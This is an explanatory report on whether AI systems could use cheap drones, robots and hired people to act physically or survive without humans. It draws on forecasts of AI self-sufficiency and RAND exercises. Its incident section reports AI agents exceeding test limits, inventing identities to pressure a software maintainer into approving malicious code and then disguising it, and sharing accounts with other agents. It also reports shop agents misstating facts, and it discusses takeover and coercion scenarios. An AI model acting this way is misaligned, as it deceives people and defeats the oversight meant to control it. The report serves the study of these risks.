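The FAA set further conditions in its certificate for Zipline's test sites. Each drone needs a geofence and an independent system for ending the flight safely. If a drone loses its satellite signal, flights have to stop as soon as they safely can. The company has to name a person responsible for the operation and keep a list of its pilots, and whoever repairs a drone has to sign for the work. An AI could do much of the planning, but it could not meet these conditions without people. The FAA can also cancel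 the certificate at any time.

### Machines built to come back

Starship's robots have made 10 million deliveries, or about 3,300 for each robot in its current fleet, although robots it has since retired made some of them. An FPV drone in Ukraine usually makes only one trip, so the two kinds of fleet work very differently.

Spare motors, parachutes and charging docks are worth paying for when a machine makes thousands of trips. If its satellite signal or radio link fails, the safe response is to stop or go home. A one-way drone needs none of this equipment, and its makers want it to keep going when the signal fails. Jamming might therefore halt a delivery fleet, while a military drone with terminal guidance could keep going.

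Unlike Ukraine's FPV drones, delivery drones can charge, launch and steer themselves, so a hijacked fleet would be ready to fly. But the hijacker would have to get past the drones' built-in limits, and the company's staff could cut the power to the docks.

Replacing losses would also be hard. Zipline's factory can make 15,000 drones a year, or about 41 a day. At that rate, Zipline could sustain a fleet of only about 820 drones if it lost 5% of them each day. Wing plans a factory in Texas that could build tens of thousands a year, according to Simplify. Both factories' output would be small compared with Ukraine's. If Ukraine's factories make 8.5 million FPV drones a year, they make 15,000 in about 15 hours.

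## Incidents involving AI agents, hired people and small devices

To use cheap machines against people's wishes, an AI system would first have to buy them, persuade people to provide them, or take over machines that someone else owns. The machines would then have to cause trouble far out of proportion to their price. Real incidents are relevant to each of these steps, but no publicly known case combines them all. In nearly every case, people supplied the intention, the money or most of the physical work.

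### Running a shop and hiring its staff

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, its partner in the office drone test, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic reports that the agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods but lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account it had made up. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and secretly acted as the wholesaler, so the agent never had to order from a real one.

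Newer models and better tools got rid of most loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), and the business spread to New York and London. Making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped a lot. Giving it an AI "CEO" did not help much, because the CEO approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The sums were small. In one message, the CEO recorded $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

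The agents also had a weak grasp of what they were allowed to do. They were ready to agree to a type of onion contract that US law has banned since 1958, until an employee pointed out the ban. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire a staff member as its security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the rate was below California's minimum wage. It also could not pay for goods by itself, so a person had to approve each purchase.

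In a later experiment, an agent called Luna runs a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, with a larger budget and employees. The shop's owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reports. Staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna's mistakes included staff scheduling errors and large, unnecessary orders.

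These experiments make it plausible that an AI could run a business that buys drones and hires people to look after them. But a company backed Luna from the start and signed for the money, the lease and the jobs. An AI acting in secret would have to set up such a company or use someone else's. Strange orders would also be a bigger problem for it because they attract attention. On the other hand, the models in Project Vend are more than a year old, and Anthropic's staff were trying to trick them, while ordinary suppliers would mostly want to make a sale.

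### Websites where agents can hire strangers

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks for people to do. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 public listings found on 20 February. At least 99 were posted through channels meant for software, which people can also use. The median task paid $25 per worker, and the listings had attracted 50,953 applications.

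Willing people were therefore easy to find, but there is little evidence that they did much work. Only 37 of the listings had the status "completed", and 35 of those had no worker on record. One of the two researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent in a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

RentAHuman was larger by 31 May, though not obviously more productive. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that 531 had been cancelled. Two rival sites were almost empty. After removing advertisements and other listings that asked for no work, YeckehZaare counted 779 tasks, of which 378 required someone to act in the physical world.

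Only 72 of those tasks came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, and those accounts used just 20 names. The labels may miss many agents, since all 99 listings from the software channels in February were labelled "human". One of them apparently came from an agent and asked for an urgent delivery, but Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind it. RentAHuman says on its page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it is also running an AI-managed laundromat to learn how agents hire workers and recover from failures.

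An agent that hires a stranger also has to check whether the stranger did the job. Workers were asked for a photo as proof in about 37% of the tasks in May and for proof of identity in 31%. A drone with a camera sends back its own pictures, so its operator has less reason to worry that they are fake.

Some of the February listings, such as requests to create accounts or lend an identity, looked like preparation for fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 suspicious listings with one false alarm, but the site had no such screening at the time.

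### An allegation about Gemini

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who had killed himself, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini guided Gavalas, who was suffering from delusions, on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*. The lawsuit also alleges that he went to a storage area there on 29 September 2025, armed with knives, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. No truck arrived, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

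These are one side's allegations. In May, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims are really about what the chatbot wrote and so raise free-speech questions that product liability law is not suited to (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026).

Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* uses the Gavalas case to argue that AI systems are now limited by the need to persuade a human, and that a capable robot would remove this limit. The case supports that argument poorly because, according to the lawsuit, Gavalas did go to the site, and the plan failed because there was no truck. Sending a robot would not have changed that. If the allegations are true, they are evidence that a chatbot can send a vulnerable person somewhere without paying them, and that its instructions can have little to do with what is there.

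### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has much firmer evidence about an incident in its own tests, because it could review the records of every run. In July 2026, it was testing whether AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In trying to complete the task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

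AISI found that agents had acted beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the test conditions differed from those of public use. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules.

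It is less clear whether the model understood that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) therefore examines the incident as a failure of alignment as well as a case of weak security around the test.

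The agents in this incident also helped each other in a small way, as Karnofsky assumed AIs would in his argument about AI takeover. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

The agent had no money, machine or instruction to deceive anyone when it started pressuring a stranger, the maintainer, to approve some code. But approving code takes only a few clicks, and one careful person was enough to stop the attempt. Getting someone to buy or launch a drone would be a much larger request.

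### Robots that people already own

Human researchers and intruders have shown that it is possible to take over other people's connected machines on a large scale. In February 2026, The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal had found he could reach about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums in 24 countries while trying to steer his own with a game controller. He could control them and see through their cameras. An AI coding assistant had helped him gain this access. DJI fixed the problem with automatic updates.

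In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and used the speakers to shout abuse at the owners. Ecovacs promised a security upgrade. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids that could have let an attack spread from one robot to others nearby. Unitree said within days that it had completed most of the fixes.

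The vacuums gave an intruder more information than physical power. A robot vacuum can photograph a living room and bump into furniture, but it can't leave the house, and 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries can't gather in one place. Someone might use private pictures to blackmail individual owners, but not to coerce a whole town. Unitree's flaw is more worrying in principle because its robots can walk outdoors and some have arms. RAND's researchers had warned about this sort of hijacking.

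Automatic updates like DJI's work less well for machines whose owners keep them offline, or if the intruder has locked the manufacturer out.

Consumer drones could do more outdoors than robot vacuums. DJI accounts for about 70% of the worldwide consumer drone market, according to *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief from Australia's Lowy Institute (Paterson and Khalil, 2026). The brief also reports DJI's November 2025 announcement that it would replace its built-in no-fly limits with warnings, which removes one obstacle for intruders as well as careless owners. However, most consumer drones are usually stored switched off, and software can't make them fly in that state.

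### Drones and balloons over airports

Small devices can have large effects at airports. In December 2018, London's Gatwick airport repeatedly closed its runway over three days after reports of drones. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting around 140,000 passengers. The police brought in military equipment but never identified an operator, and no clear picture of a drone emerged.

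Even a device without a motor can close an airport. On the night of 4–5 October 2025, balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes from Belarus closed Vilnius airport, disrupting about 30 flights and 6,000 passengers. Two days earlier, drone sightings in Munich had grounded 17 flights and almost 3,000 passengers. Paterson and Khalil report that many European airports stopped flights that year after repeated incursions.

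These cases support the premise that some machines only need to arrive to have an effect, but only when that effect is disruption. How much they disrupt depends on how people respond. An airport that could tell a balloon from a drone and track its path could reopen sooner. The closures in Vilnius also did not make Lithuania more compliant. After more balloons arrived that month, the country temporarily shut its border with Belarus, whose government it blamed for letting the flights continue.

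Governments have mostly responded by giving more people the power to stop drones. Britain expanded police powers in 2021 and set up restricted zones around sensitive sites. In December 2025 a US law let state and local police protect certain sites from drones, and Germany has moved towards letting its armed forces bring down drones over domestic infrastructure. A planned European "Drone Wall" has stalled for lack of coordination and political support.

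Paterson and Khalil think these measures leave large gaps. Each detection system covers a small area and needs constant attention, while possible targets include any crowd or substation. Police also have to consider the danger of a drone falling on people below. Finding the operator is hard even at well-guarded places. Investigators spent weeks looking into about 350 intrusions at 100 US military installations in 2024 without identifying who was responsible.

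### Extremists who tried to use drones

People who set out to cause serious harm with drones have had much less success than the unknown operators who flew them over airports. Paterson and Khalil say the number of violent plots involving drones has risen sharply in five years, but police stopped most of the recent plots in their account. In 2024 US authorities arrested one person over a planned attack on the Phoenix Pride parade and another over a plan to destroy a power station in Nashville. Belgian authorities foiled a plot against elected officials in October 2025, and a month later police in Queensland arrested seven people. Attacks on Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021 went ahead but failed to kill their targets.

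The arrests suggest that preparing in secret was the hard part, at least for people the police could already watch. An AI would have no home to search and no friends to inform on it. But it would still need someone to receive the goods and do the manual work, and that person would leave the usual traces.

All the plotters in the brief were human. The brief describes AI as a tool that reduces the skill an operator needs, through assisted navigation and object recognition. According to the brief, domestic extremists will not be able to match the drones used in war, although Ukraine has shown how far people can modify ordinary drones.

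### When a machine is worth more than a person

Physical AI Safety Institute says that the most advanced AI systems would "certainly" find it easier today to get people to act in the physical world than to control a robot. That seems right for tasks that need hands. For $25, someone from RentAHuman might carry a box up three flights of stairs and explain to a caretaker why they are there. The $500 drone from the parcel example costs 20 times as much, can't open a door and may be lost on the trip.

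Machines have an advantage over hired people in jobs that nobody would knowingly do. If an AI asks 20 people to take part in an obvious crime, and each has an independent 5% chance of going to the police, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report it. Drones would not report the AI, though someone selling it 20 of them might find the order suspicious. Machines can also cross fences or fly over runways in many places at once.

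However, few jobs in a harmful plan need to look criminal. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see only a description of their own task, not its purpose. A person who collects a delivery or plugs in a charger has little reason to refuse. Cheap machines may therefore matter more for replacing the one accomplice who would have to know the plan than for replacing other workers. An AI could use drones for the last step and hire people for the earlier ones who believed they had an ordinary job.

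This arrangement works best for a single disruption. A campaign lasting months would rely on the same hired people, who would learn from news reports what their work was part of, and some would quit or call the police. An AI trying to survive without people could not use this arrangement, because it depends on them.

### Which incidents become public

The known cases are a biased sample, and the biases run in different directions. AISI discovered Mythos 5's behaviour because a security alert flagged unusual traffic leaving its systems. Without the alert, the agent might have carried on longer, and AISI might not have published anything. Successful deception is harder to notice than failed deception, so public reports probably overrepresent failures. They probably overrepresent failed extremist plots too, because police announce arrests but can't announce a plot they missed until someone carries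 it out.

Other biases make AI agents look more dangerous or more foolish than they usually are. AISI chose permissive conditions to see the most that a model could do, and Anthropic's staff spent months goading Claudius. Journalists visit a shop because an AI runs it and write about what went wrong. The OECD's database of AI incidents includes an entry on Andon Market, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), whose AI-written summary says that Luna lied, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. A business that uses an agent without trouble would not appear in such a database.

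It is therefore hard to judge how common incidents are from a count of them unless someone also counts the times when nothing happened. AISI counted both in its tests. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% of its 35 runs, but these rates apply to one kind of difficult task with the safeguards off.

There is no known case of an AI obtaining machines and using them against people. This is stronger evidence that large attacks haven't happened than that small ones haven't. A fleet of drones attacking a city would certainly be noticed. A few drones over an airport would also make the news, but at Gatwick nobody ever found out who was responsible. AISI is now reviewing its past tests of AI agents for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

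## Expert estimates of whether AI could keep its machines running without people

An AI system that had to keep running without people could use cheap drones to inspect a pylon or carry a small part, but it would need other machines for most repairs.

Ajeya Cotra defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 as a set of AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips, power stations, robots and factories that the software depends on. If AI could run a power grid but people still did all the repairs, there might be too few robots to take over when the people died.

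Repairs would be the most urgent work, because without them the AI would lose power. It could at first make more copies of itself by rewriting its software to run on fewer chips. Eventually it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods it would need substitutes for scarce materials, and protection from its own industrial pollution and from geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

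### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated in Asterisk whether AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree partly about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra mostly blames the software. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially the hands, which have far fewer touch sensors than human hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots lack even the sensors to record the touch data they would need to learn from. Others answer that robots can make up for this with different sensors, as self-driving cars do with radar. One way to settle the question for a particular task is to have a skilled person operate the robot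 remotely, because if the person succeeds where the AI fails, the body is good enough for that task.

Lee also acknowledges that robots' poor dexterity might matter less than he expects. If cheap, reliable robots became plentiful, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs, and robots with clumsy hands could then do most jobs. This scenario is the closest that cheap machines come to making AI self-sufficient, but it requires them to be reliable as well.

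Repairs are Lee's other main worry about robot bodies. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a robot worked for seven days between breakdowns, and each repair took two days of another robot's time, including making the parts, repairs would use up 29% of the fleet's working time. If each repair took more than seven days of robot time, the robots could not keep themselves running. A low price doesn't solve this problem, because a part can be cheap to buy and still take a lot of work to make.

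Lee expects the remaining faults to take a long time to fix. He says Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. He draws the same lesson from the slow spread of sidewalk robots. Cotra asked whether a steady doubling in humanoid production would justify projecting the trend forward. Lee agreed that it would for manufacturing and costs, but not for how long robots last or how easy they are to repair.

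### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that companies could train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She adds that AI might become good enough at learning that it could do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her ten-year forecast assumes progress on both.

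Lee is not sure that automating chip factories further would be very profitable. The factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, and replacing the remaining staff might save salaries without producing more chips. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can supply, so anything that helps TSMC build and staff new factories would be valuable.

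Even with enough money, the training may be slow. In an earlier debate with Cotra, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks in real organisations. An AI that had to learn this after the workers had gone would find it harder, because it could not ask anyone for help and might ruin equipment it could not replace.

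### How many people an AI would still need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She and Lee disagree about how small that number could get before AI systems need no people at all. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain an AI civilisation with only thousands of people doing the leftover jobs. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

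His reason is that the work is spread across many places. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be at that mine to do the other 1%, and the same is true of telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces. If an AI's supply chain had 20,000 sites and each needed only five people to cover every shift, the AI would need 100,000 people. To manage with a few thousand, it would have to concentrate its industry in far fewer places or automate most sites completely.

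Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation because it is usually cheaper to pair a specialised robot with a person who feeds it parts and fixes it. A rapid increase in humanoid robots, but not in specialised ones, would therefore persuade him that self-sufficiency was near. Cotra would count either kind as evidence of progress towards self-sufficiency if it took over more of the work.

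They agree that AI could direct people long before it could replace them. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do the same work affordably, but he doubts people would tolerate it.

### How fast factories could make the robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots factories made in 2025 and how many they could make if demand surged at the end of 2027. The estimates assume that human managers and workers still run the factories.

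| Machine | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | About 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Factories made about 1,000 drones for every humanoid in 2025, and drones will probably still far outnumber humanoids in 2030. Drones, the machines best suited to disruption, are therefore arriving in large numbers well before the humanoids that AI would seem to need to keep its machines running without people.

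Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. One obstacle to faster growth is the supply of precision gears for the joints. Today's entire output of suitable gears would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 40,000–120,000 factory workers, not counting the people who make the parts.

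Lee thinks getting from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots would take 10–20 years. The ambitious figures in the table suggest that reaching 100 million could take less than 10. If factories were making 5–10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and output then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2033 or 2034, six or seven years after demand took off. But this growth would start only when robots became useful enough to cause the surge in demand, and Lee doubts that this is close.

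Robots might eventually speed up their own production, which some researchers call an industrial explosion. As a rough guide to the starting speed, US manufacturing would take about two years to produce goods worth as much as its own buildings and equipment. Good AI management might shorten that time, but the output would have to consist of the right machines, and new factories take time to build.

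Damon Binder's estimate is much faster. He designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and calculated that it could double in size in weeks, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Others point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because nobody knows whether the comparison applies to machines. Binder's design is more informative, though power is only one part of an economy, and the slowest essential part would limit the rest.

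### Cotra's later forecasts

Later in 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided her forecast into stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can keep it going without people, however badly. No major industry has reached this stage yet. If people stopped farming, for example, the tractors would sit still and output would fall to zero. At "parity", losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output.

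Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting AI to learn physical jobs from much less data, so that automating chip factories and power stations would mainly require installing AI and enough machines. If research took the full five years to reach supremacy, physical automation would have about five more years to catch up before her ten-year mark in 2036. That might be enough time to make the millions of robots she thinks necessary, but making 100 million would be difficult.

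In January, Cotra had also given a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026. In the most likely version of that outcome, AI quickly surpasses the top human experts, then finds a way to support itself with about 10,000 humanoids or other machines that people already own. This would require an extraordinary gain in efficiency, because she estimates that AI now relies on tens of millions of people.

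Her record does not show a consistent bias. In her forecasts for 2025, she overestimated progress on almost every AI benchmark but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She expected revenue to triple, but it grew almost sevenfold, according to published figures. Benchmark progress and revenue are both weak evidence of how long robot joints will last.

### RAND's search for a way to cause extinction

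Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an engineer and a mathematician, approached the question of whether AI could survive without people by asking whether it could kill everyone, regardless of whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would prove them wrong.

The RAND team considered nuclear war, disease and deliberate overheating of the climate as ways AI might cause human extinction. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The team could not rule out extinction by disease. It judged that deliberate overheating could make the planet uninhabitable, but RAND's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, says AI's role in this is unclear, according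 to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The team thought an AI would need four capabilities, including the ability to survive without human maintainers. Isolated groups of people would outlive the first disaster, so the AI would have to keep operating after society collapsed. But the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report as quoted by The Sociable. The report also says an AI would need human help or "generally capable robotics" to act physically in the disease scenario.

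Critics of the study object that a much more capable AI wouldn't have to limit itself to three methods that people already know about. This objection to the hypothesis is fair, since failing to describe a scenario doesn't show that none exists. The study is more useful as a list of obstacles, because an AI using an unfamiliar method would still have to power its chips and repair its machines.

Another objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered within a day. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it needed to become self-sufficient. The comparison shows that people could lose control without going extinct. It is weaker evidence of what drones could do alone, because the German army was already in the country and stayed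 to enforce the surrender.

### Would an AI doom itself?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably destroy itself too, because no one would be left to run the power grid or make replacement chips. The group estimates that AI processors last five to seven years, and they come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

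The group accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but thinks relying on untested skills would be reckless. Even very high confidence in each skill might not be enough. If the AI's survival depended on restarting 100 industries and it had an independent 99% chance of success with each, it would have only a 37% chance of restarting them all.

An AI could practise first, but AI Impacts says people would notice it making chips or running its own grid. This objection is strongest if the AI practises in secret. If Cotra is right that chipmakers will pay to automate their factories, people will organise the practice themselves and welcome every success. The warning sign would then be hard to distinguish from ordinary business, especially if automation came gradually and each step removed only a few jobs.

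The AI could also make do with less. A reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it overlooks obvious partial solutions. One is stockpiling. If chips lasted six years on average and failed at random, an AI that could manage with a tenth of its original chips would have enough for about 14 years, provided it could keep the power on. It might also use older, simpler chips, or equipment built so that even a clumsy robot could replace a whole faulty unit. These measures would keep the machines running longer, but they would not meet Cotra's definition, which requires growth.

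An AI might instead keep people working. AI Impacts argues that enslaving or persuading the workers it needs until it learned their skills would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because the workers are spread across the world. That seems right for workers who know what they are supporting. But most people in a supply chain never ask who ultimately benefits from their work, so an AI that paid its bills would not have to persuade them.

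None of these precautions would matter to an AI that did not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. But the group acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI could do something similar. An AI might also care about surviving but misjudge how much it depends on people.

### What dependence prevents

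An AI that needs people has a strong reason not to kill them all or permanently destroy the industries it relies on, but much less reason to avoid a local blackout. If its computers were in Texas, closing an airport in Lithuania would barely affect it. Even a larger disruption might suit it if the damage were temporary or if it had backup power.

An AI that depended on people could also coerce them. Rulers have always needed their subjects' labour, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while people still did key physical jobs. The AI would then have a reason to keep its workers alive, though not to treat them well. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before humanity could lose control of it. The list includes long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, but not running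 a chip factory.

An AI's dependence on people also gives them some power over it, since they could strike or switch it off. That power grows with the number of workers the AI needs. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be very hard to control, but Cotra warns that once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers could be enough to keep it running.

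RAND's exercise on a rogue-AI crisis suggests that switching off an AI could be difficult. Smith and colleagues opened the scenario with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories. In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the affected machines but did not know which ones to target or whether the government could shut them down. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines in advance.

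The AI in the exercise relied on some of the same infrastructure as the public, so cutting off its power might also have cut off power to homes and hospitals. Players wanted backup systems for essentials such as food, finance and health care. Backups would reduce the damage an AI could do and make it easier for people to turn off the main systems.

### Forecasting without past cases

No AI has ever run an economy, so forecasters have to reason from other evidence. Lee starts from sidewalk robots and self-driving cars, while Cotra puts more weight on how quickly AI's abilities have improved. Neither approach is obviously wrong, and the choice between them explains much of the gap between estimates of ten years and fifty.

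Estimates of extinction risk have the same problem. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to estimate the risk from AI by averaging the risks from other dangers that people say could cause extinction, such as asteroids and biological warfare. One averaging method gave 0.00539% and another gave 0.000365%, about 15 times lower. Both used the same dangers, and a different set could have changed the answer far more. Axios describes experts' odds of AI-caused extinction as gut feelings.

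Crisis exercises do not produce probabilities. The four runs of RAND's scenario had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Because the designers decided what the AI agents could do, the exercise is mainly evidence of what officials would want to know and which tools they would find missing. Rich Girven reports that RAND has done 52 runs across nine scenarios, with over 1,400 hours of play. Repeating the exercises can show which problems keep coming up, but not how likely the scenarios are.

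The choice of scenario also limits what officials learn. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three newer exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France dealt with criminals misusing an AI model for cyberattacks. This danger is more familiar and does not require anyone to think about an AI that maintains itself.

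Engineering analysis can sometimes do better when there are no past cases to go on. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI suggests studying future technologies similarly, by assuming a certain number of AI workers with given abilities and working out how long a particular project would take them. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. The method is also better for showing that something is possible than for predicting when it will happen.

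Self-sufficiency suits this approach because people can already observe much of the work involved. Cotra wants someone to map the whole process of making and powering AI, record which jobs people do and which robots do, and track how many people the process still needs. Researchers could start with one chip factory and count the jobs that would stop the production line if nobody did them.
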